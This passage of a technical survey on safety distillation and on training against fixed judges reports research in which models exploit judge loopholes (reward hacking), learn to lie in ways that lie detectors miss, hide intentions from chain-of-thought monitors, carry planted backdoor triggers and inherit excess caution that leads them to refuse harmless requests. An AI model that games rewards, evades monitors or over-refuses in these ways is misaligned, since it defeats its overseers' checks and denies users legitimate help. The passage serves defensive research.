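SafeSteer applies its 50-token penalty at every position of an answer, while EOPSA picks a few positions and compares the whole distribution there. EOPSA's teacher is the instructed copy of the student, whose rescue rate falls as an unsafe answer gets longer. Liu and colleagues use that rate to limit how much the student writes. Every 50 updates, they measure it at 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens and set the limit to the greatest length at which the teacher still rescues at least 75% of answers. On Qwen3-1.7B, the limit began at 128 tokens and rose to 1,024 after 50 updates.

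The schedule alone helps a little. Without any selection of positions, Qwen3-1.7B gave harmful answers to 13.9% of harmful prompts after training with the changing limit, compared with 14.9% with a fixed limit of 512 tokens and 17.2% with one of 1,024. A developer who doesn't want to measure rescue rates could therefore fix the limit at 512, which raised the rate of harmful answers by only one percentage point.

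Selecting positions matters more. Liu and colleagues found that about 8% of positions accounted for 80% of the divergence between the teacher and the student, but 71% of these positions had nothing to do with safety. At those positions, the teacher's instructions had changed its grammar, its style or its confidence in a word that the student would have written anyway. Training on all of the divergent positions therefore devotes much of the update to copying style.

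EOPSA compares the student's likeliest next token with the teacher's and keeps a position in three cases:

- **Pivot.** The teacher turns away from the task with a word such as "But" or "Wait", and the student doesn't.
- **Risk.** Either token is a word about harm or refusal, such as "illegal".
- **Intent.** The student's word continues the task, such as "create", while the teacher's examines the request, such as "check".

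Model families phrase these turns differently, so a language model such as GPT-4o compiles each family's word lists before training, using separate harmful prompts. The loss is the forward KL averaged over the kept positions. The table compares EOPSA with self-distillation on every token.

| Model and training | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning score | Tokens trained per answer |
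|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 45.6% | 0.2% | 62.8 | – |
| Every token | 16.5% | 6.8% | 60.5 | 654 |
| EOPSA | 8.9% | 6.2% | 61.7 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 28.6% | 1.2% | 74.7 | – |
| Every token | 5.8% | 4.0% | 73.9 | 644 |
| EOPSA | 1.9% | 6.2% | 74.3 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, original | 54.8% | 1.4% | 66.7 | – |
| Every token | 24.4% | 5.4% | 66.1 | 617 |
| EOPSA | 3.9% | 14.6% | 66.7 | 3.5 |

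The best evidence for the word lists comes from a comparison in which every method trained on about 2% of positions. Qwen3-1.7B gave harmful answers to 19.6% of harmful prompts after training on random positions, 14.7% after training on the positions with the largest divergence, and 10.0% after training on positions selected using the word lists. The word lists' advantage can't be explained entirely by each token carrying much more weight than in ordinary training, which happens because the loss is averaged over so few tokens, since the random positions had the same extra weight. In another run, training on intent positions alone reduced harmful answers to 10.7%, with fewer than one trained token for every two answers.

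The differences in reasoning are small, and scores on some tests varied by two or three points between repeated evaluations. Over-refusal is the more serious concern because it rose well above the original model's level in all three cases. On the DeepSeek model, it was nearly three times as high as with training on every token. Nearly every token position kept for training moves the student towards caution, so the selection removes the training signal for style but also much of the signal that might have balanced the refusals.

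Liu and colleagues got better safety and reasoning from forward KL than from reverse KL, whereas Li and colleagues found that reverse KL preserved more mathematics and coding ability. The choice of positions may explain the difference. EOPSA keeps positions where the student and the teacher would write different words. The student often gives the teacher's word little probability there, and reverse KL then pushes only weakly toward that word. SafeSteer's students already refused most harmful requests, so a strong push was less necessary.

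### Adjusting the pull on each example

Developers often add a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning to keep the model close to a safe starting version, called the reference model. The penalty usually has the same weight on every example. If the weight is low, harmful examples still damage the model, and if it is high, the model has trouble learning the new task.

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, let a classifier or judge set the weight. This safety critic gives each example or batch a risk score *s* between 0 and 1, and the loss is

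$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \beta = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference. Suppose *β* can range from 0.1 to 0.9. A harmless recipe with a score of 0.05 gets a *β* of 0.14, so the model mostly learns the recipe. A bomb-making guide with a score of 0.95 gets a *β* of 0.86, so the model mostly stays close to the reference.

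Scoring each example separately, rather than averaging over the batch, keeps low-scoring examples from diluting a high score. If one example scores 0.95 and the other 15 in its batch each score 0.05, the average is 0.11 and *β* is only about 0.18.

Goel and colleagues describe two critics. One is a linear probe on the reference model's hidden states at the last token of the prompt, with evidence pooled over several layers. It adds little compute and ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 90% of the time. The other is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which rates the models' answers from 1 to 5.

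This combines the two kinds of supervisor. The critic determines how strongly the reference model influences the student, and the reference model determines what the student should write instead. If the critic wrongly flags a harmless question, the student stays closer to the reference model, which probably answers the question, rather than being trained to refuse. Missing a harmful example does more damage, because the student learns the harmful answer at nearly full strength.

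Goel and colleagues first fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples for 20 passes. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the ASR to about 97%, while the adaptive penalty kept it between 1.7% and 9.1%, close to where the models started. Constrained SFT, an earlier method that keeps the first few tokens of each answer especially close to the reference, had rates of 4.3% to 14.0%. But the harmful examples contained nothing worth learning, so a very strong fixed penalty would presumably have worked too.

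In the more revealing backdoor test, half of the 300 examples paired a harmful prompt with a refusal, and the other half added a nonsense phrase to the prompt and gave a harmful answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, four of the five models gave harmful answers to 90% to 95% of prompts that included the phrase. With the adaptive penalty, the rates for those four were 4% to 18%, compared with 21% to 46% with Constrained SFT.

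But the penalty also kept the models from learning the refusals. Without the phrase, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the two Qwen models' rates from 17.0% and 18.9% to about 3%, while the adaptive penalty reduced them only to 12.3% and 12.7%. The critic probably gave both halves of the data high scores, because a probe that takes only the prompt as input can't distinguish a dangerous answer from a refusal.

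Training data that looks harmless can also weaken safety. In a third test, 100 examples taught the models to act as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". The average ASR was 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.8% with the adaptive penalty, a much smaller relative improvement than in the first test. I suspect the improvement was smaller because the critic had less to detect.

The absolute figures are uncertain. After adaptive training, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, has a harmful-answer rate of 1.7% in one set of results and 13.3% in another on the same benchmark. The paper also names GPT-4 as the grader in one place and gpt-oss-20b in another. If gpt-oss-20b both set the penalty and graded the answers, the results could make the method look better than it is.

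Dynamic Safety Shaping (Peng et al., 2025) varies the strength of the safe teacher's signal within an answer. It uses the ordinary loss on safe passages and a KL penalty on unsafe ones, but a safety classifier must repeatedly score partial answers.

### What each method needs

| | ROPD | SafeSteer | EOPSA | Adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | A harmful or task label for every example | 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts, plus 100 harmful ones for training | Harmful prompts and word lists for the model family | Labelled prompts to fit the probe, or none with a judge |
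| Teacher probabilities | The top 50 tokens at each position | The same 50 tokens at each position | The top 512 tokens at kept positions | The reference model's distribution, which can be stored in advance |
| Answers from the student during training | None | Eight per prompt | One per prompt | None with the probe |
| Intact safe checkpoint | Yes | No, if the current model can still refuse | No, if the current model can still refuse | Yes |

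All four need the teacher and the student to share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They meet this requirement automatically because each teacher is a version of the student. With an outside teacher such as SafeLM and a Llama student, the developer would first have to align the two vocabularies, and the word lists and token lists would no longer match exactly.

The adaptive penalty suits a developer who is about to fine-tune a safe model on data of doubtful origin. ROPD is for a developer who learns after fine-tuning that the data was harmful and still has the original model. Without the original, SafeSteer and EOPSA are still options if steering or instructions can make the damaged model refuse. A developer can check this on a few hundred harmful prompts before training.

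## When the target model learns to satisfy a fixed judge

A judge's test accuracy measures how well it scores answers collected beforehand. Reinforcement learning keeps shifting the target model's answers toward higher scores. When the judge wrongly passes a bad answer, training reinforces that answer as strongly as a good one. The judge can be far less accurate on these new answers, even though it hasn't changed.

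Suppose a safety classifier passes every refusal and wrongly passes 2% of harmful answers. The target model refuses a certain disguised request 1% of the time and answers it harmfully the other 99%. The classifier passes 2.98% of the answers, and about two-thirds of those are harmful. If the harmful answers that pass share a feature, such as opening with a refusal before giving the content, the model can learn to produce that feature every time.

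### How true quality peaks and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurement of this effect, called overoptimization. Human ratings of every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then trained a language model to score well on one of these smaller models, which they kept frozen, and tracked how both reward models scored its answers.

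Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the current model and the starting model. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gain in true quality:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d^*$. With the illustrative values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.4, the curve gives:

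| KL divergence from the starting model | 1 | 5 | 20 | 80 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in true quality | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.79 | 1.11 | about 0 |

The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout, eventually in rough proportion to *d*. A developer who tracked only that score would see steady improvement while the model lost all its earlier gains.

Larger reward models had a lower *β* and nearly the same *α*. In the example, lowering *β* to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to about 106 and raises the best gain from 1.79 to 3.09. More training data for the reward model also helped. A larger target model gained less from training, but its true quality peaked at almost the same KL.

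The fall in quality probably comes from judge errors that grow as answers move away from those the judge was trained on. Simple random noise can't explain it. If the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better in true quality. Picking higher-scoring answers would then still improve quality, but only half as much as it raises the score.

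Training directly on preference pairs has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same overoptimization curve fits DPO and similar methods, which need no separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues' work left open how far a model can safely drift for a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

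$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is the KL limit. Once *K* passes log *M*, further drift brings no more benefit. Ten times as much data therefore supports only about 2.3 more units of KL. The formula fitted their experiments closely, but they picked or reweighted sampled answers instead of using reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement, so a developer can't simply read off a limit for GRPO.

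These experiments used general instructions. They establish the shape of the problem, but not where the peak lies for a safety classifier.

### Which errors the model finds first

A judge may have dozens of flaws that the target model never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which flaw a model would exploit first. In their experiments, judges grade answers to math problems by comparing them to a reference answer. Some accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution.

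Their prediction uses a quantity called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

A pattern's exposure is $N \times \hat{p} \times \mathrm{FPR}$, where $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat{p}$ is how often the starting model writes the pattern, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is how often the judge accepts it. Suppose the judge accepts one pattern 90% of the time, but the model writes it in only 0.3% of answers. With 256 answers per step, its exposure is 0.7. If the judge accepts a second pattern only 30% of the time, but the model writes it in 4% of answers, its exposure is 3.1, so the model is predicted to exploit the second pattern first.

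The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model almost never wrote such patterns by itself, with only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers containing one. The researchers therefore planted 14 patterns in its fine-tuning data at different rates, then ran GRPO against seven judges. The model learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and was the model's most frequent pattern in only two.

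In six further runs, the team planted two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. The predictions from exposure were correct in all six runs. They were less accurate later in training, because a pattern that the judge accepts more often can overtake the first one.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved in one or two of eight attempts. This is because GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer answers in its group. The advantage is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of the group and about 0.7 when it accepts 64%. On a hard problem, an answer that fools the judge may be the only one rewarded in its group.

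A disguised request is a hard problem in this sense if the target model nearly always answers it harmfully. Exposure also explains why a model rewarded only for safety soon learns to refuse everything. It already refuses fairly often, and the classifier passes nearly every refusal.

A developer could measure exposure before safety training by sampling answers from the starting model, finding harmful ones that the classifier passes, and grouping them by pattern. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 samples, about 5% of what one training run generates, but they knew which 14 patterns to look for. Sampling will miss a pattern that the starting model writes once in 100,000 answers, but a long training run might still find it.

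### The judge's ability and the gap to the target model

One theory is that exploitation gets worse as the target model becomes more capable than its judge. Another is that the judge's own ability matters most. A developer with a weak target model could safely use a weak judge if only the gap in capability mattered, but might need a stronger judge if the second theory is right.

To separate them, Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics with several frozen judges. The judges assessed whether each solution was correct but had no reference answer to compare it with. The table shows results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

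| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, start → later in training | Model's accuracy, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |

Most of the exploits were ordinary wrong solutions, written fluently. In one, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

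Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers by the end. Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be exploited less by the end (a correlation of −0.69). Size alone doesn't reliably predict exploitation, as the differences between the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show.

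The evidence on speed is weaker. A judge 6.3 times the size of its target model should last at least as long as one 4.9 times the size if the gap sets the pace. In the experiment, the smaller model fooled its 3-billion-parameter judge 3.5 times sooner than the larger model fooled its 7-billion-parameter one. This contradicts the gap theory, but Wang concludes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the theories formally. (Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the paper under his direction, and he checked the results.)

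Two control runs for each model used correct answers as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by 5.4 percentage points in these runs, so its lack of progress with the judges was due to the judges. The smaller model showed no clear improvement even with a perfect reward.

Much larger models show the same pattern. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics with the weaker Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The reward rose while accuracy peaked and then declined, and the model exploited a still weaker judge faster. That last result doesn't settle the question, because weakening the judge also widens the gap between the judge and the model.

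The danger is probably smaller in refusal training than the mathematics results suggest. A weak model may be unable to solve a mathematics problem, but almost any chat model can refuse a request, so it can earn the reward without exploiting the judge. In the Jev experiments, signs of exploitation rose only slightly under the yes-or-no reward and fell when the reward was a probability. The borderline answers under the Qwen team's hybrid reward suggest that rewards that discourage refusals remove some of this protection.

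### Adversarial Reward Auditing

A reward model's hidden states may contain signs of exploitation that are missing from its final score. Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA) trains a detector on those states in two stages (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*).

In the first stage, a language model called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A small classifier, the Auditor, takes the reward model's hidden state for an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward also depends on getting past the Auditor, and the Auditor keeps training on the Hacker's newest outputs. In the second stage, the developer freezes the Auditor and trains the real target model with the reward

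$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

where *R* is the reward model's score, *A* is the Auditor's probability and *γ* sets the severity. On test answers with similarly high scores, *A* averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With *γ* = 2, an answer that scores 0.9 keeps a reward of 0.71 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. (The scores must not be negative, since multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.)

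The experiments cover padded answers, code that cheats its tests, and sycophancy, which here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees. Sycophancy comes closest to safety, and none of the experiments involves harmful requests. The table shows two of the tasks for Llama-3.1-8B and includes several simpler defences.

| Training | Sycophantic answers | Helpfulness | Cheating on code tests | Coding problems solved |
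|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

ARA reduced exploitation the most and kept nearly all the helpfulness. Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining a reward model repairs it only once, while the Auditor works throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen in the second stage, so the target model could learn to exploit it too. A better explanation may be that the Auditor was trained repeatedly against an opponent that was learning to get past it, which put it under more pressure than ordinary training does.

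An Auditor can also miss kinds of exploitation it wasn't trained on. One trained on sycophancy was fairly good at detecting padded answers, and one trained on padded answers was fairly good at detecting sycophancy, but transfer to or from code cheating was not much better than guessing. Exploitation spread more easily than detection. A Hacker rewarded only for cheating on code was sycophantic in 58.7% of cases, up from 36.2%.

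### Training against detectors of deception

Detectors of deception or harmful intent raise a more serious problem, because a model that learns to evade them is unsafe and harder to catch. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when this happens. They built 65,000 examples in which a model could answer a question truthfully or contradict information it had been given. They fitted a linear detector to hidden states from 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest.

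The labels simulated careless raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless the detector flags it. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches 70% of lies, lying at random earns an average of 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, much less than the 1 earned by telling the truth. Yet models trained with GRPO against detectors that caught less than 70% of lies gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. They had learned to write the kinds of lies that the detector missed.

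Three conditions affected the outcome:

- **Detector accuracy.** GRPO produced mostly honest models when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies.
- **Exploration.** DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detector accuracies. A model that learns from stored pairs can't try out many lies and see which ones score well.
- **Closeness to an honest model.** With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong KL penalty brought deception down towards zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers deceptive and undetected. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty mattered much less.

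The detector was always applied to the original model's hidden states, so the trained models could evade it only through their wording. Many of their lies scored just below the threshold but still higher than honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught these lies, but with more false alarms.

Later work suggests that accuracy before training isn't enough. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on tasks with loopholes and penalised it when a probe or a judge detected cheating. On the coding task, most runs still ended in cheating. They also simulated monitors that made random mistakes. These worked as well as or better than real monitors of the same or higher accuracy, because their mistakes had no pattern for the model to learn. This supports the earlier point that a supervisor's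 systematic errors do more damage than random ones.

Models trained against a probe first exploited mistakes it already made on certain kinds of text. Their hidden states shifted so that the probe gave the same text a lower score, but only after cheating had become common. Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed more cheating, but models also learned evasion more often under them. In two other tasks, where the problems were inventing facts in biographies and agreeing with patients' mistaken diagnoses, better-designed monitors sometimes kept the problem at its original level.

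### Whether an auxiliary head carries the same risk

PreSafe also trains a model through a classifier on its hidden states, but the incentives differ. In the detector experiments, one part of the reward favoured lying or cheating while another penalised getting caught, so evading the detector increased the reward. PreSafe's fine-tuning loss and head loss both favour refusing harmful requests. The head loss falls when BERT's verdict is easier to predict from the hidden states, so it discourages hiding that information. BERT produces its verdicts before training, so the target model's outputs can't change them.

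The remaining danger is that the hidden states lead the head to predict a refusal while the model's answers stay harmful. A developer can look for this by comparing the head's predictions with the model's behaviour on held-out requests. If the head predicts refusals more and more often but the refusal rate doesn't rise, the training signal no longer tracks the behaviour. Because this can happen, a good score from the head is weak evidence of safety.

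The risk would be much closer to that of a lie detector if a developer froze a probe and used it to penalise the target model whenever the model's hidden states looked harmful. The evidence on frozen probes is mixed. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes another team's finding that a probe stays largely reliable when its score is used as a training signal, as long as no gradient passes through it. *Drop the Act* (2026) used a frozen probe to discourage reasoning written for show after the model had settled on an answer. The probe still separated that reasoning perfectly from genuine reasoning on coding problems.

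Wong and colleagues found the opposite. An ordinary penalty, with no gradient through the probe, was enough to make the hidden states change in ways that evaded it. Their tasks rewarded the model for cheating, which may explain the difference. Blocking the gradient seems to reduce the risk but not remove it. PreSafe's gradient does pass through its head, but the head is trained along with the model and penalises nothing that another part of the loss rewards. None of these experiments tested a head of that kind, so the case for its safety rests mainly on the incentives its training creates.

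### What the countermeasures achieve

**Limits on drift.** Gao and colleagues found little benefit from a KL penalty. It made true quality level off earlier, as stopping early would, but didn't improve quality at any given distance from the starting model. Cundy and Gleave found that the penalty could determine whether the model became honest. This may be because their models began with honesty training, so staying close to the starting model preserved honesty. If a target model starts out answering harmful requests, a strong penalty could keep it unsafe. It would be better to penalise the target model's distance from a safer reference model.

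Averaging several reward models reduced sycophancy in the ARA comparison from 67.6% to 49.8%, but helpfulness fell by 12.3 points. Reward models trained on the same data tend to share errors, which limits what averaging can correct. Judges from different model families may share fewer errors. When Wang gave a Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges, it accepted only some of those that had fooled two of the Qwen judges and almost none of those that had fooled the weakest one. These results favour combining different kinds of supervisor over adding copies of one.

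**Early stopping.** Stopping training when actual performance peaks would avoid most of the damage, but the training judge's scores can't show when that happens. Kenton and colleagues could find the peak because mathematics problems have known answers. In safety training, an independent judge and people who check a sample of answers at each checkpoint have to take the place of known answers. Stopping at the first sign of exploitation may be too early. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the judge began to accept many more wrong answers before accuracy on the training problems peaked. The choice of independent judge also matters because outside graders can disagree widely, as they did in the Qwen3Guard experiment.

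Kenton's team also tested debate, in which the model learns to criticise its own solutions for the judge. This kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Debate needed a word limit, because without one the critic learned to win by writing at length.

**Retraining the judge.** In the ARA comparison, retraining the reward model on the Hacker's outputs worked better than a KL penalty or several reward models. But one fix may not be enough. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern a model exploited, the model switched to another only 10 to 20 training steps later. The developer would have to keep collecting new answers, labelling them independently and retraining the judge. The labels should be independent because labels from the old judge would carry its mistakes into the new one.

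Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the one used for labelling. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is a natural choice. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising bad intentions in the reasoning could teach a model to hide them while it kept misbehaving. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought.

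The Qwen team's rewards conflict with this approach because they also score the reasoning, so training optimises it too. SInternal's reward ignores the reasoning, which leaves harmful reasoning unpunished but makes it more useful as evidence. However, Wong and colleagues cite work suggesting that penalising outputs alone can also lead a model to obscure its reasoning.

Using a held-back monitor to choose between checkpoints applies a little selection pressure to the monitor. Gao and colleagues' formula for picking the best of *n* answers gives a KL of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. As a rough comparison, picking the best of 10 checkpoints would correspond to a KL of about 1.4. In Wang's comparison of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges, the runs with KL measurements had reached a KL of 5 to 16 when exploitation began. Filtering every training answer with the same monitor would apply far more pressure,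 and the developer would then need another monitor to check the result.

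## What a frozen teacher passes on, and when to update it

A student that never exploits its teacher can still copy the teacher's faults. The teacher may be too cautious or out of date, or it may have traits that nobody has noticed. Freezing the teacher preserves these faults, but updating it to follow the student can create new ones.

### Inherited caution and blind spots

A developer who puts safety rules in a teacher's context wants them to change only the answers to dangerous requests. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the rules changed much more. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that handles images and text, on about 9,000 examples. The teacher was the same model with a written constitution in its context, and the loss was reverse KL on the student's own answers.

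The student became safer and much less helpful. On the BeaverTails-V benchmark, judges rated its answers safer than the original model's in 64.5% of comparisons, but more helpful in only 25.0%. In one example, someone asked how circuses train elephants. The original model described the methods and said they were abusive, while the student began by declining to help.

The constitution had made the teacher's answers short, cautious and repetitive. Reverse KL amplified this by penalising the fuller explanations that the teacher now rarely wrote. Adding forward KL wherever the teacher was uncertain brought helpfulness back to 45.9%, but safety fell to 50.8%, hardly better than with no training.

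Wen and colleagues explain the lost helpfulness with a geometric model. Safety and expressiveness are two directions in a space of possible answers, and *ρ* measures how far they point the same way. When an answer goes past the safety limit by an amount *e*, the constitution pushes it back, and part of the push acts on expressiveness:

$$v \approx \frac{\rho}{1-\rho^2}\,\beta\eta\, e$$

*β* and *η* set the strength of the push. If *ρ* is −0.1, about 10% of the push reduces expressiveness, and if *ρ* is −0.5, about 67% does. Reducing a language model to two directions is a drastic simplification, so this is better read as an analogy than as a measurement.

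Their fix, COPSD, retrains the teacher before distillation on two kinds of examples, both with the constitution in context. On ordinary prompts, the target is the original model's own answer, so the teacher learns to keep its normal style when the constitution is present. On safety prompts, stronger models first write answers under the constitution. Judges filter these answers, the original model rewrites them in its own words, and the developer samples them to match the usual range of lengths. The retrained teacher then supervises the student's answers as before. A second version of COPSD adds a reward model.

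The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B. SIUO tests situational safety, where the danger depends on the image and the question together, and MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about images.

| Training | Judged safer than original | Judged more helpful | SIUO safety | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0% | 50.0% | 68.9 | 74.8 |
| Teacher with constitution, not retrained | 64.5% | 25.0% | 77.8 | – |
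| Fine-tuned teacher, no constitution | 62.1% | 62.7% | 60.5 | 64.1 |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 50.7% | 85.0 | 57.3 |
| COPSD | 77.8% | 81.3% | 78.4 | 72.7 |
| COPSD with reward model | 84.2% | 75.3% | 81.4 | 72.5 |

COPSD removed most of the excess caution, but its student scored lower than the unrepaired teacher's student on three of the six safety benchmarks. The largest drop was on VLGuard, from 91.7 to 81.1. The repair is also easy to overdo. With five passes over the teacher's training data instead of two, the share of the student's answers judged safer fell from 77.8% to 55.7%. Leaving out the original model's own answers lowered the MathVista score to 64.6.

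The table also shows a clear case of a student inheriting its teacher's blind spot. The fine-tuned teacher without a constitution scored 60.5 on SIUO, and its student fell from 68.9 to the same score. On a second test of situational safety, the student fell from 77.3 to 69.5, slightly below the teacher's 71.5. The student started out better than its teacher on both tests and lost that advantage by copying it. Wen and colleagues report that COPSD students can outperform their teacher, but they tested the teacher without the constitution it had while supervising, so the comparison is biased in the students' favor.

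A developer can detect both problems by running the teacher, the original student and the trained student on the same prompts. A student that has inherited the teacher's caution gives shorter answers and refuses harmless requests that it used to answer. The developer can see the same caution in the teacher before training starts. To find blind spots, the developer can look at prompts that the original student handled correctly and the teacher did not.

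### Text the teacher didn't write

In on-policy training, the teacher has to give probabilities for text that the student wrote. *O²PD* (2026) tested how well a teacher handles such text by having Qwen3-4B, the teacher, finish mathematics solutions that Qwen3-1.7B, the student, had begun. Alone, the teacher solved 85.8% of the problems and the student 73.8%, but the teacher's accuracy fell as the student's part of the solution grew longer. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the teacher's accuracy dropped markedly on student solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and recommends distilling only the beginning of those solutions.

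Mistakes in the student's text are one obvious cause, but the teacher's unfamiliarity with the text seems to matter too. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) kept Qwen3-8B as the teacher and changed which model wrote the earlier steps of each task. Students learned most when the teacher had written those steps, and less when a larger or stronger model had. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes, so the teacher's probabilities were probably less useful because the text was unlike its own. On search tasks and questions that needed several facts, however, the teachers stayed reliable on the students' text.

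The training loss is a poor guide to any of this. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the average KL can be low even when answers are wrong. The same could happen with harmful answers. Halfway through a list of instructions for making a weapon, the teacher and the student may predict the same next instruction, so the KL is close to zero even though the answer is harmful.

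EOPSA's rescue rate measures the same weakness in safety training, and it rises as the student learns to begin its answers safely. A run that also teaches long reasoning, tool use or a new language could instead make the student's text less familiar to the teacher. Every few hundred updates, the developer can have the teacher finish a sample of the student's half-written answers and count how many end safely. If that number falls while the loss looks normal, the teacher's guidance is getting worse. The sample should include harmless requests, since an unreliable teacher may also start refusing those.

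One remedy is to use the teacher only where it still works. When *O²PD* applied the loss to the first 20% of each answer, the student and the teacher also agreed more on the rest. Another is to prepare the teacher before distillation, as *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) does by using reinforcement learning to train it to reach correct solutions from the student's openings. The survey describes one method that repeats such preparation as the student changes, and another that does it once and then freezes the teacher.

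These methods come from work on math problems, where a program can check the final answer. A safety version would need a judge to decide whether the teacher had recovered, and the teacher could learn to exploit that judge.

### Verdicts that go out of date

A frozen teacher can also become wrong as the world changes. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of familiar misuse but only 30% of a new kind. While the new kind makes up 2% of harmful requests, the overall catch rate is 93.7%, and few people would notice a problem. If the new kind's share grows to 20%, the overall rate falls to 82%.

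New tools change what counts as harmful. "Clear out the old accounts" is a harmless request to a chatbot that can only write text. An agent with database access might respond by deleting customer records, and a teacher trained on conversations has little basis for judging that action.

Policy changes are worse in one respect, because the old teacher then trains the student away from the current policy. For example, OpenAI moved from refusals to safe-completions. A teacher that had learned the older policy would give high probability to a flat refusal and low probability to the partial, careful answer that the new policy favors.

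To tell whether a frozen teacher is out of date, the developer needs recent prompts with new human labels, sorted by date. An old test set won't work, because the teacher's score on it never changes. The teacher is out of date if it agrees with people on last year's prompts but disagrees with them on this month's. With 200 recent harmful prompts, a measured catch rate of 85% is accurate to within about five points, which is enough to notice a serious decline.

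### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the procedure:

1. Tell a model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. Have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
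3. Throw out every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the new model for its favourite animal.

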